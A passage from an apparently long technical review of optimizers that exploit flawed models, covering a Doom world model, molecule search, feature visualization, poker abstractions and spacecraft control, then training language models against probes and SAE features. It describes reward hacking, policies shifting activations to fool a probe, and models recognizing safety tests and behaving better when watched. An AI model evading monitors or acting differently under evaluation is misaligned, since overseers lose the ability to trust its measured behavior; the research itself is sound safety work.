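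In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Because the simulator had learned to predict likely frames rather than enforce the game's rules, unusual movements could lead to impossible events. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

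They remedied this by making the simulator more random. It predicts a range of possible next codes, and a temperature setting controls how much the sampled codes vary. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average simulated score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
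| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were almost perfect in the simulator but did no better than random actions in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the simulator, which was harder.

Exploitation doesn't explain all of the failure at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired no matter what the agent did, so any policy would have survived and the controller had nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because they depended on how the controller moved. Real tests were still necessary after adding randomness, since only scores in the real environment showed that 1.15 was the best temperature.

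For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed collecting new data with the trained agent, retraining the simulator on it and repeating the cycle. Later systems such as Dreamer work this way, so the simulator keeps learning about the states the policy reaches. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still uses the Doom agent as an example of a policy that exploits a neural network's quirks.

### A search that left the training data

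Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, in which methane is "C". Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues, in *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016), trained an encoder to turn these strings into lists of numbers and a decoder to turn the numbers back into strings. An optimizer could then search for good molecules by adjusting the numbers. Because the space of possible numbers might contain large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings, they used a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the encoded numbers during training, to reduce these areas.

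A search over a model's codes for molecules can end up far from the training data, where the codes often fail to decode to valid molecules. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) added different amounts of noise to the codes of known molecules and decoded each code 500 times. Codes further from the training data gave valid molecules less often, and the codes chosen by the search gave them least often. Far from the data, the decoder often produced methane, perhaps because methane is written "C" in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and "C" is by far the most common character in that notation.

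The search used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to decide which code to try next. It picks the code $z$ with the highest expected improvement,

$$\mathrm{EI}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ f(z) - \eta)\big]$$

where $f(z)$ is the uncertain score of the code and $\eta$ is the score to beat. This formula favors uncertainty. Suppose a familiar code is certain to beat $\eta$ by 0.5, so its expected improvement is 0.5. An unfamiliar code has a predicted score of exactly $\eta$, but with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2. Its expected improvement is about 0.8, so the search picks it. The search can therefore leave the training data even if the statistical model is right about how uncertain it is. The formula doesn't consider whether the code will decode to a molecule at all.

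Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato therefore multiplied the expected improvement by the probability that the code decodes successfully. If that probability is 0.9 for the familiar code and 0.05 for the unfamiliar one, the values become 0.45 and 0.04, and the search picks the familiar code. They estimated the probability with a classifier trained on about 235,000 codes, half from known molecules and half from random points.

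With this constraint, more than 80% of the chosen codes decoded to "drug-like" molecules, compared with less than 5% without it. The test was lenient, since it required only a valid string of about five characters or more. The share of unique new molecules improved much less, possibly because the constrained search kept producing the same ones. But the new molecules' average scores on three measures of quality rose from the 36th, 14th and 11th percentiles of the training data to the 92nd, 72nd and 79th.

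The constraint did not correct the measures. One of them scores a molecule higher the more it dissolves in an oily liquid rather than water, with no upper limit, although a good drug needs a moderate value. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato kept this measure only to compare their method with earlier ones. A search restricted to valid molecules can still exploit a bad score, just as a latent-action policy can exploit a faulty reward with readable text.

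Chemists have since developed notations such as SELFIES, in which every string represents a valid molecule. These notations eliminate invalid strings but don't make the score more accurate.

### Images that activate a unit without resembling its concept

In feature visualization, an interpretability method, researchers start with an image of random noise and use an optimizer to repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase the activation of one unit in an image classifier. They hope the final image will show what the unit detects.

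*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) found that optimizing an image to activate a unit in a neural network, without constraints, produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that the network responds to strongly. Some of what the unit detects may eventually appear, but the patterns dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a network respond wrongly. Part of the cause appears to be layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient the optimizer uses to change the image.

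Researchers have tried several remedies. Blurring the image at each step removes fine noise, but also real edges. Shifting, rotating or resizing it slightly favors patterns that survive small changes. Optimizing the input to an image generator trained on real pictures gives the most realistic results, but these may be weaker evidence about the unit because it's hard to know how much of the picture comes from the generator.

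*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. In one design, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. A small classifier inside the network detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, then passes on the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a donut unit for synthetic images. When Geirhos and colleagues used this method to shuffle the visualizations of a whole layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in a layer nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy.

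They also tested an unaltered network. For each class of object, they compared the activations produced by photographs with those produced by the visualization. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualization differed from photographs of its own class about as much as photographs of unrelated classes did. Similarity increased only in the last third. The visualizations therefore activated the final unit by a largely different route from real images, although this test covered only last-layer units in one network.

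Even a perfectly optimized visualization shows only the inputs at which a unit is most and least active. Two units can both range from 0 to 1 and have the same extreme inputs, yet on another image one unit's value may be 0.1 and the other's 0.9. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no prediction rule based only on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint.

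They recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images. Labels for language-model features usually come from real passages. This avoids unnatural inputs, but the labels still rely on the strongest examples.

### Poker strategies fitted to a simplified opponent

An optimizer can also go wrong when its simplified model limits what an opponent can do. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{18}$ game states, too many for early poker programs to solve. Researchers instead solved an *abstract game*, which treats similar hands as identical or allows fewer bet sizes. They looked for an equilibrium of that game, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own.

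Researchers usually judge such a strategy by its *exploitability* in the full game, which is how much more it loses to the best possible opponent than an optimal strategy would. They expected more detailed abstract games to produce less exploitable strategies.

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested simplified, or "abstract", versions of Leduc hold'em, a game with two kings, two queens and two jacks that is small enough to solve exactly. When neither player in the abstract game could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players could tell their cards apart, exploitability rose to 359.9. Adding bet sizes to the abstract game sometimes increased exploitability too.

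A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. The numbers are player 1's winnings, and player 2 loses the same amount.

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 plays c | Player 2 plays d |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstract game allows player 1 only B and player 2 only c. Player 1 has to play B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. If we add A to the abstract game, player 1 switches to it, because A earns 8 against c. But in the full game, player 2 can respond with d, and player 1 earns nothing. The extra option made player 1's strategy worse because the new strategy relies on player 2 being limited to c, a restriction that doesn't exist in the full game.

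Waugh and colleagues proved that giving player 1 more strategies in the simplified game can't worsen player 1's worst-case result in the full game if player 2 has every option from the full game. Solving the simplified game then maximizes that worst-case result over player 1's available strategies, and adding strategies can't lower the maximum. However, they considered it infeasible to keep all of player 2's options in large poker games.

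In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated the exact exploitability of strategies for limit Texas hold'em for the first time. Each calculation took about 76 days of processor time. In their tests, larger abstract games consistently gave less exploitable strategies, so the problem in Leduc hold'em seems uncommon in the full-size game.

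Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, also found that as the algorithm approached an equilibrium of the abstract game, exploitability in the full game first fell and then slowly rose. It rose from 277 to 305 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game with one abstraction, and from 241 to 289 with another. A player who always folds is exploitable for 750. The damage from overoptimization was therefore modest, and stopping early would have avoided most of it.

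Their remedy, CFR-BR, restricts the player's strategy but lets the opponent use the full game. It calculates the opponent's best responses only as needed, which cuts the memory required to store the opponent's strategy from about 140 terabytes to one gigabyte. With the same two abstractions, exploitability fell to 92.6 and 60.7. The player's simplified view of the game therefore allowed much better strategies than training against a simplified opponent had produced.

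However, in direct play, the safer strategies lost to the ordinary strategies that used the same abstraction, by about 17 to 26 thousandths of a big blind per game. The ordinary strategies were optimized to play against opponents limited by that abstraction, and the safer strategies had that limit.

Poker programs later became less dependent on a single simplified game. *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) presents ways to solve the end of a game in finer detail. Johanson's (2016) thesis covers the first solution of an imperfect-information game that people play competitively.

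### Controllers that shake what their model leaves out

A large, flexible spacecraft can vibrate in many patterns, or *modes*, each with its own frequency. *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis* (Balas, 1981) examines how to control these vibrations in a proposed solar power satellite. Engineers can reduce them with sensors, a computer and thrusters, but the computer can't track every mode. If it tracks too many, its commands arrive late and may make the vibrations worse. Engineers therefore design the controller around a few modes and leave out the rest.

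However, the sensors also pick up vibration from the omitted modes, and the thrusters also make those modes vibrate. Balas calls the first effect *observation spillover* and the second *control spillover*.

A simple beam shows how the two can combine. Suppose the beam has length 1 and rests on supports at both ends, so the shape of mode $n$ is $\sin(n\pi x)$. A motor pushes on the beam at $x = 0.25$, and a sensor measures its velocity at $x = 0.75$. The controller applies a force of $-g$ times the measured velocity, which should slow the vibration. If we ignore small interactions between modes, this changes the damping of mode $n$ by

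$$g\,\sin(0.25\,n\pi)\,\sin(0.75\,n\pi)$$

A controller of strength $g$ adds $0.5g$ to the damping of mode 1 but subtracts $g$ from that of mode 2, because the motor and sensor are on parts of the beam that move in opposite directions in mode 2. If both modes have a natural damping of 0.1 and $g$ is 0.2, the damping of mode 1 doubles to 0.2, while that of mode 2 falls to −0.1, so mode 2's vibrations grow. A model with only mode 1 predicts that a stronger controller always damps the beam faster.

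In 1978, Balas demonstrated this by simulating a beam with one motor and one sensor at different points. The controller handled three modes well but made an omitted fourth mode unstable. When a filter removed the fourth mode from the sensor readings, the motor's effect on that mode became negligible. The instability required a loop in which the omitted vibration reached the sensor and the motor then amplified it. In the formula above, the change in damping is likewise zero if either sine is zero.

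Engineers can now include the omitted modes in their guarantees. Selivanov and Fridman (2023), in *Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs*, use a few of a beam's modes to design a controller that limits how strongly outside disturbances shake it. They point out that the calculated limit is wrong if the design ignores the remaining modes. Their method guarantees the limit for the whole beam.

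### How far do the parallels extend?

In all five cases, a good result in the simplified model or a high activation was poor evidence about the full system. People found the problem by testing the result in the real game, decoding the codes, comparing activations with those from photographs, computing the best opponent or simulating the omitted mode. Adding detail to the model did not always help, and it made the Leduc strategies worse. Several remedies kept the simplified model but changed what the optimizer could exploit, such as by adding randomness, avoiding codes that were unlikely to decode or giving the opponent its full set of options.

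The Doom agent is most like Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe-trained model, because neither had access to the true score during training. Cho and colleagues' steering policy had no simulated outcome to exploit, because it was rewarded when the actual language model answered correctly.

The parallel with molecule design is weaker because a program can easily detect an invalid molecule, which let Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato label hundreds of thousands of codes and train a classifier to avoid bad ones. A steered language model can produce fluent text that is wrong, and there is no similarly easy test of whether a feature's label is still accurate.

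The optimizer in feature visualization has more freedom than most language-model policies. It can adjust every pixel continuously and calculate how each change affects the unit being visualized. A policy that writes text has to choose whole tokens and learns only from the resulting reward, so it may miss exploits that an image optimizer would find. Steering is closer to feature visualization because it changes activations directly and can produce values that no text would.

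Poker differs because exploitability is measured against an opponent who knows the strategy and responds perfectly. A policy that solves math problems has no such opponent, although a safety policy might face users who look for its weaknesses. The Leduc result also depends on a restricted opponent. If a fixed reward measures exactly what people want, giving a policy more features to choose from can't lower the best result it could achieve, though it may make that result harder to find.

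Spillover is the closest match for steering with SAE features. Cho and colleagues' policy also reads the reconstruction error, and its steering can affect parts of the computation that no feature describes. Giving the policy only the SAE's reconstruction would be similar to filtering the sensor readings. But engineers can use a beam's equations to calculate the modes they leave out, while nobody has a list of what an SAE omits. Filtering also worked for the beam because natural damping makes a disturbance in an omitted mode die out, and a language model has no known equivalent. If steering changes one word, that word stays in the text and influences everything the model writes after it.

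## Which training designs limit the exploitation?

A policy gains from fooling a probe only if the probe's score affects training. In some designs the score's average effect is zero, while in others the score can outweigh the task result. The designs that avoided collapse on Countdown and math all kept an exact check of the final answer, so the evidence for them comes from tasks where a probe is least needed.

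### A baseline that leaves the objective unchanged

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using their probe only to reduce noise in training. Their algorithm samples $G$ responses to each problem and compares each response's reward with a baseline, normally the average reward of the other responses. They would use the other responses' average probe score instead:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} v_j$$

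The reward $r_i$ still comes from the exact checker, and $v_j$ is the probe's score for response $j$. Training multiplies $A_i$ by $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$, the change in the model's parameters that makes response $y_i$ more likely. Since the baseline $b_i$ comes from other, independently sampled responses, its average contribution for a given problem is

$$\mathbb{E}[b_i]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

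The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, therefore, the probe doesn't push the policy in any direction, and the policy gains nothing by exploiting it. But if the baseline included the response's own probe score, the policy would gain from responses that the probe scored low.

A bad baseline still makes training noisier. If half the responses are correct, a baseline of 0.5 gives an average squared advantage of 0.25. If the probe instead set the baseline at 0.99 for every response, close to what it did at the end of the collapsed runs, the average would be 0.49.

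Yeung and Ramaswamy implemented this design but never compared it with the standard baseline. Any benefit would probably be small, because a nearly perfect probe's scores have almost the same average as the rewards they replace.

### Selecting which responses count

In one tested design, the model wrote eight responses to each problem and trained on only the four with the highest probe scores. The rewards still came from the checker, so a wrong answer with a high probe score enters the update with a low reward, which usually makes it less likely. Correct answers with low probe scores contribute nothing, so training still favors the kinds of correct answer that the probe scores highly. The design also discards half of the generated responses.

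The first answer in each response was correct 59.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% after ordinary training with the checker. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, and Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret this as the model learning to commit early to a correct answer. But an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. In some of their other runs, the training program stopped every response at its first answer. If it did so here too, the probe was never applied to extra answers and could not have selected against them.

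### Capping the reward

The other design tested multiplies the probe's score by the checker's. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise, so the reward for a wrong answer is at most 0.1.

The capped reward removes the incentive for the collapse described earlier. One run rewarded only by the probe ended with 7.3% accuracy and a probe score of 0.99. Under the capped reward, that model would receive at most about 0.16 per response. The starting model, which had 29% accuracy, would receive more than that if the probe gave its correct answers an average score of just 0.6.

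The probe still affects the rewards for correct answers. A correct answer with a probe score of 0.9 earns 50% more than one with 0.6, even if they differ only in style. A correct answer with a score below 0.1 can earn less than a wrong answer that gets the maximum probe score.

Training with this reward did not collapse, and first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, 2.8 points above ordinary training. With one response per problem, neither this gain (p-value about 0.18) nor the 1.5-point gain from selection was statistically significant. The 2.8-point gain looks highly significant if all 8,000 test responses are treated as independent, but they were 16 responses to each of 500 problems. Comparing each problem's average over its 16 responses would have used all the data without that assumption.

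Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that results improve as the probe's influence on training falls. Their experiments don't isolate that influence, because the two designs that avoided collapse also kept the checker in the reward. A better test would keep the checker throughout and vary only the weight of the internal signal.

### Using features to assign credit within a solution

*SAEPO* includes such a test. The method uses SAE features to give some tokens in a solution more credit than others.

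For each question, the model writes eight solutions and the checker separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones. A frozen SAE encodes the activation at each token. The program then compares each token's code with those in the other solutions, giving the closest matches the most weight. A token scores highly if it resembles tokens in correct solutions more than tokens in incorrect ones. After rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the program adds them to the usual advantage:

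$$A_t = A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\hat{S}_t$$

The default weight $\alpha$ is 2, which gives the features considerable influence. If half the solutions are correct, the outcome advantage is about 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. A token in an incorrect solution therefore gets positive credit whenever $\hat{S}_t$ exceeds 0.5.

Unlike the probe baseline, this score depends on the token the model chose, so its effect doesn't average out. *SAEPO* splits the expected effect into an error term and a push toward higher success rates that gives some questions more weight than before. The paper doesn't prove that the error term is small.

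SAEPO has a safeguard that the Countdown probe lacked, which is that each batch compares fresh solutions with fresh labels from the checker. If the policy started using the same reasoning template in every solution, the template would be as common in incorrect solutions as in correct ones, so it would earn almost no credit.

The table gives average accuracy on six math tests and two coding tests. GRPO and GSPO are standard training algorithms that compare several solutions to the same question.

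| Model and algorithm | Math, standard | Math, SAEPO | Code, standard | Code, SAEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO | 35.56 | 38.68 | 8.47 | 9.11 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSPO | 36.63 | 39.55 | 7.69 | 8.21 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 48.43 | 49.97 | 12.11 | 17.68 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSPO | 47.73 | 50.15 | 13.03 | 16.60 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GRPO | 35.29 | 41.92 | 8.25 | 10.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GSPO | 41.71 | 43.07 | 10.16 | 12.08 |

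These averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. In the first row, almost half of the math gain comes from seven more correct answers on a test with 83 problems. But SAEPO also scored higher in all three repeated runs of that comparison, averaging 39.3% against 36.0%.

On the smallest model with GRPO, average math accuracy rose from 36.8% with a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$ to 38.1% with 1 and 38.7% with 2, then fell to 35.8% with 4, only slightly above the accuracy without SAEPO. Each value had only one run, but accuracy varied by only about half a point between repeated runs, so the drop at 4 is probably real.

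Other controls tested whether the signal depends on SAE features. Reversing the scores cut accuracy to 25.5%, so their sign matters. Replacing SAE codes with raw activations gave 36.5%. The researchers separately compared three encoders trained on the model's own math solutions. Accuracy was 40.1% with the SAE, 38.5% with an ordinary autoencoder without sparsity, and 35.4% with a network trained to predict correctness. The ordinary autoencoder provided about two thirds of the SAE's gain over standard training, even though people could not easily name its features.

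The researchers also changed single steps in existing solutions. Adding an error lowered the edited tokens' scores by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing one raised them by 0.16. The scores respond to correctness, though only weakly when an error is fixed. These solutions came from the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores still respond this way after training optimizes for them.

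SAEPO needs little extra compute. The SAE calculations make each training step about 1.4% longer, and training the SAE for the smallest model took about eight GPU-hours.

### Training without an exact checker

Many tasks have no exact checker, so the probe must provide more of the training signal. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to pick the better response in each pair, then trained the model on those preferences. Only the ranking within each pair affects training, so an extremely high score has no more effect than a slightly higher one. A consistent bias in the probe would still affect many pairs.

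They also tried averaging ten separately trained probes. This helps only with errors that the probes don't share. If the errors of any two probes had a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten would still leave 82% of a single probe's error variance.

Another choice is which copy of the model the probe reads. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why this matters. Suppose training penalizes a response $y$ by $c_\theta(y)$, the probe's score when it reads the current model with parameters $\theta$. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

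$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part changes which responses the model writes. The second changes the model's activations so that the same response gets a lower penalty. The second part is zero if the probe reads a fixed copy of the original model, as it did when Prasad and colleagues trained against false claims. The probe can also read the current model, with the second part left out of training, but the score of a given response may then drift as the model changes.

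In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) used probes to train two language models to be less willing to comply with harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A shift in the activations could produce this result. If the probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, subtracting $s\,w$ from every activation lowers its score by $s\lVert w \rVert^2$. Later layers can add $s\,w$ back, leaving the text unchanged.

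Updating the probe on the current model's activations after each training step counters such shifts. Harmfulness fell substantially with this change. In a separate honesty experiment, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on the type of probe.

The less harmful models explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses, though, at the checkpoints chosen for further tests. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other responses were garbled. The probes penalized harmful content but didn't specify what a good response would be. Answers stayed coherent after the honesty training.

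Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire as Prasad and colleagues do, revisited the harmfulness task by applying a fixed direction to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. This reduced harmfulness more than the updated probes did at the same level of general ability. So a fixed detector can work if the policy can't change the activations the detector uses. However, Fel and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and a different way of finding the direction, so the frozen copy may not explain the whole improvement.

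Even with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy can still produce text that the probe scores incorrectly. Fel and colleagues found that with longer training, the policy produced moralizing text or repeated refusals that still scored well. The frozen copy also takes up extra memory, and the probe may become less accurate as the policy's writing becomes less like the original model's.

### Limiting what the policy can change

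When features are the actions, designers can restrict the interventions themselves. In CRL, Cho and colleagues allow one feature per token. This makes it harder to move the activation in a direction that no feature describes. Suppose $m$ perpendicular feature directions each have an overlap of $c$ with such a direction. An equal push along all of them has an overlap of

$$\frac{mc}{\sqrt{m}} = c\sqrt{m}$$

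With $c = 0.05$, one feature has an overlap of 0.05, while 58 features, the average number in Ferrao and colleagues' larger model, reach an overlap of 0.38. But this limit applies only to a single token. A policy can choose a different feature at the next token, and the effects can build up through the text.

CRL's masking limits the policy largely to features already active in the answer, which keeps most interventions related to the context. CRL also uses the same fixed strength for every feature. This limits the size of each intervention, but amplifying a naturally weak feature can still push it far beyond its usual range. A tighter limit would keep each feature within the range of values it reaches on ordinary text.

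CRL and FSRL also keep the reconstruction error. This protects the model's abilities, but it doesn't make a feature's label more accurate.

Latent-action methods can also keep a policy close to its training data, but the policy may still exploit errors in its estimates of future reward. In Zhang and colleagues' wall simulation, adding noise to the actions used to train those estimates removed a false peak from them, but the policy still chose almost the same action every time and performed poorly. It did better when it was rewarded for varying its actions.

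These limits make sense in principle, but none of the studies measured whether they reduce the exploitation of feature gaps.

### Checks that would expose exploitation

Even a well-designed reward needs checks that don't rely on the feature or probe it uses. The table lists the most useful checks and the experiments that used them.

| Check | Full version | Partial version |
|---|---|---|
| Random features instead of the chosen ones | CRL, robot selector | Countdown, for steering only |
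| Always the most active feature | CRL | – |
| An evaluator not used in training | Countdown with the probe as the only reward, FSRL, robot selector, harmfulness and honesty | False claims, with some labels checked by hand |
| A new probe or SAE trained afterwards | Harmfulness and honesty (new probes) | SAEPO and false claims, which tested the old SAE or probe on the trained model |
| Tests on other tasks | CRL, FSRL, false claims, harmfulness and honesty | SAEPO, with other tests in the same subject |

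Comparing learned feature selection with selecting random or most-active features shows how much of a gain depends on the learning. For CRL, an untrained rule could reproduce most of the gain in refusals. SAEPO's reversed scores are a useful control, but random scores of the same size are still needed to test whether some of the gain comes from adding variation to the training signal.

A separate evaluator is the most direct way to detect a policy that exploits its reward. The exact checker served as one in Countdown, but CRL's test on harmful requests had none.

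Fitting a new probe to a model after training shows whether a concept is still detectable. Libon and colleagues found that new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before.

A linear probe may miss information that a more flexible one can detect. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize birds while a method called LEACE removed linear information about the background from one layer. At that layer, the original background detector scored 0.44 and a new linear probe only 0.59, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. The layer still encoded the background nonlinearly, and linear probes could detect it again two layers later.

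For an SAE, the equivalent check is to train a new dictionary on the policy's activations and compare its features with the old ones. *SAEPO* reports only how well the old dictionary still fitted the smallest model. On math solutions, the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, and at least 94% of the 1,000 most frequently active features remained in the top 1,000. This suggests the activations changed little, but a feature can remain frequently active while its meaning changes. CRL and FSRL leave the language model's weights unchanged, so their new dictionaries would have to be trained on steered activations.

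Tests on tasks outside the training set can reveal damage that the reward doesn't measure, such as the loss of math ability under FSRL. SAEPO's tests covered only math and coding, the subjects used in training, so they could not have detected damage to other abilities.

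## Should interpretability tools be used to control models?

Developers can control a model through its interpretable features by setting a feature by hand, having a program search for good settings, or using features in training. The first two methods, called steering, leave the model's weights unchanged, so developers can turn them off. Training changes the weights and may also make the interpretability tools less accurate on the new model. Most of the disagreement is about training, because developers want to use the same tools to check whether the trained model is safe.

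### Setting features by hand

In 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating Feature Steering*, an early test of steering with strengths set by hand. Durmus and colleagues steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias, then measured bias with the BBQ benchmark and general ability with other tests. Strengths between −5 and 5 on their scale could change the bias scores with little loss of ability. Stronger steering lowered the ability scores and could eventually make the model unusable.

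The labels did not reliably predict side effects. For example, amplifying a feature for awareness of gender bias also raised the model's age bias. Amplifying a feature for neutrality lowered all nine kinds of bias that BBQ measures, but perhaps partly by making the model answer "can't tell" more often. The same explanation is possible for CRL's results on BBQ.

Trying features by hand is a weak form of search. If none of the 29 features had any effect, noise would still make the best one appear to have an effect of about 2 standard deviations.

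*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, derives a steering vector from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, instead of from a dictionary of features. A language model writes prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. These vectors reliably detect when a model expresses the trait, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025). Subtracting a vector from a fine-tuned model's activations weakened the trait but also lowered the model's MMLU score.

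Anthropic has since used steering to test models before release. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report released with the model in 2025, describes tests in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, and misbehavior became more common in some of them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind names Anthropic's work on this model among the case studies that influenced his views on the field.

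Steering a model so that it doesn't recognize a test can have side effects that distort the conclusion. If the suppressed direction also helps the model notice suspicious requests, the model may misbehave because it has become less cautious, not because it no longer recognizes the test. Steering along random directions of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, but it can't rule out this more specific explanation.

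Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, added a tool that describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, the measured rate of this belief exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. The rate on ordinary use, the control, was 4%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

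Measured awareness also moved in the predicted direction when the researchers steered it. This is fairly weak support, because steering alters the activations that the tool describes. The measure also responded as predicted when the researchers edited the tests to change how realistic they were, which is better evidence because those edits changed only the model's input.

Steering a model by setting its features by hand seems most useful in experiments, where a person can compare several conditions and discard misleading results. Using it to control a publicly deployed model is harder to justify, because the side effects of steering reach users.

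### Letting a program choose the settings

Automatic search has achieved little so far. Cho and colleagues' policy barely outperformed simple rules on most of the tasks where they compared the two, and Ferrao and colleagues' larger model lost its math ability.

One advantage of search over training is that developers can place a monitor where the search cannot change how the model processes text. If a program steers at a single layer, the earlier layers compute exactly what they would in the unsteered model given the same text, because the steering vector is added after them. A probe on those earlier layers works as if it were reading a frozen copy of the model.

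A steering vector shifts the reading of a probe placed after the intervention whenever their directions overlap. This could push a borderline case across the probe's threshold even if the model's behavior stays the same. A probe placed before the intervention avoids this direct shift, but it can't detect anything that steering makes the model compute but not write.

A program can reasonably search for steering settings if an exact check grades the results and nobody treats the log as an explanation. If a proxy grades the results instead, steering can still cause damage while it is on, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

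### Guiding what a model learns

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, makes a more ambitious proposal. It describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or reward, and try again. Any dataset also teaches the model things that nobody intended, and developers have to guess what those are. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this complaint some support. It says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

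Goodfire proposes to examine what each training example would teach, then choose which parts the model learns. In the essay's example, a model trains on math solutions written in the style of a pirate. It gets better at math but also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire compares the training gradient with SAE features. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activation at token $t$, and $f_{i,t}$ is the value of feature $i$ there, the score for that feature over $T$ tokens is

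$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

Features related to pirate speech and math both get large scores, as do some incidental features, such as one for transitional phrases that begin with "So". A person could then ask for the math without the pirate speech. Goodfire also imagines a language model making these choices for every example, guided by a written constitution.

The formula gives a feature a score of zero whenever its value is zero, however strongly the gradient pushes along its direction. Goodfire cites *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations, as a reason to examine the training process. But the features involved in those unrelated situations may be inactive on the training text, and the score would then miss them. Goodfire calls the method somewhat hacky and says that the field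 needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

### Why blocking a feature fails

Goodfire argues that removing the pirate direction from each gradient, the obvious way to prevent pirate speech, eventually fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns to represent it another way. Its principle is not to "fight" gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss.

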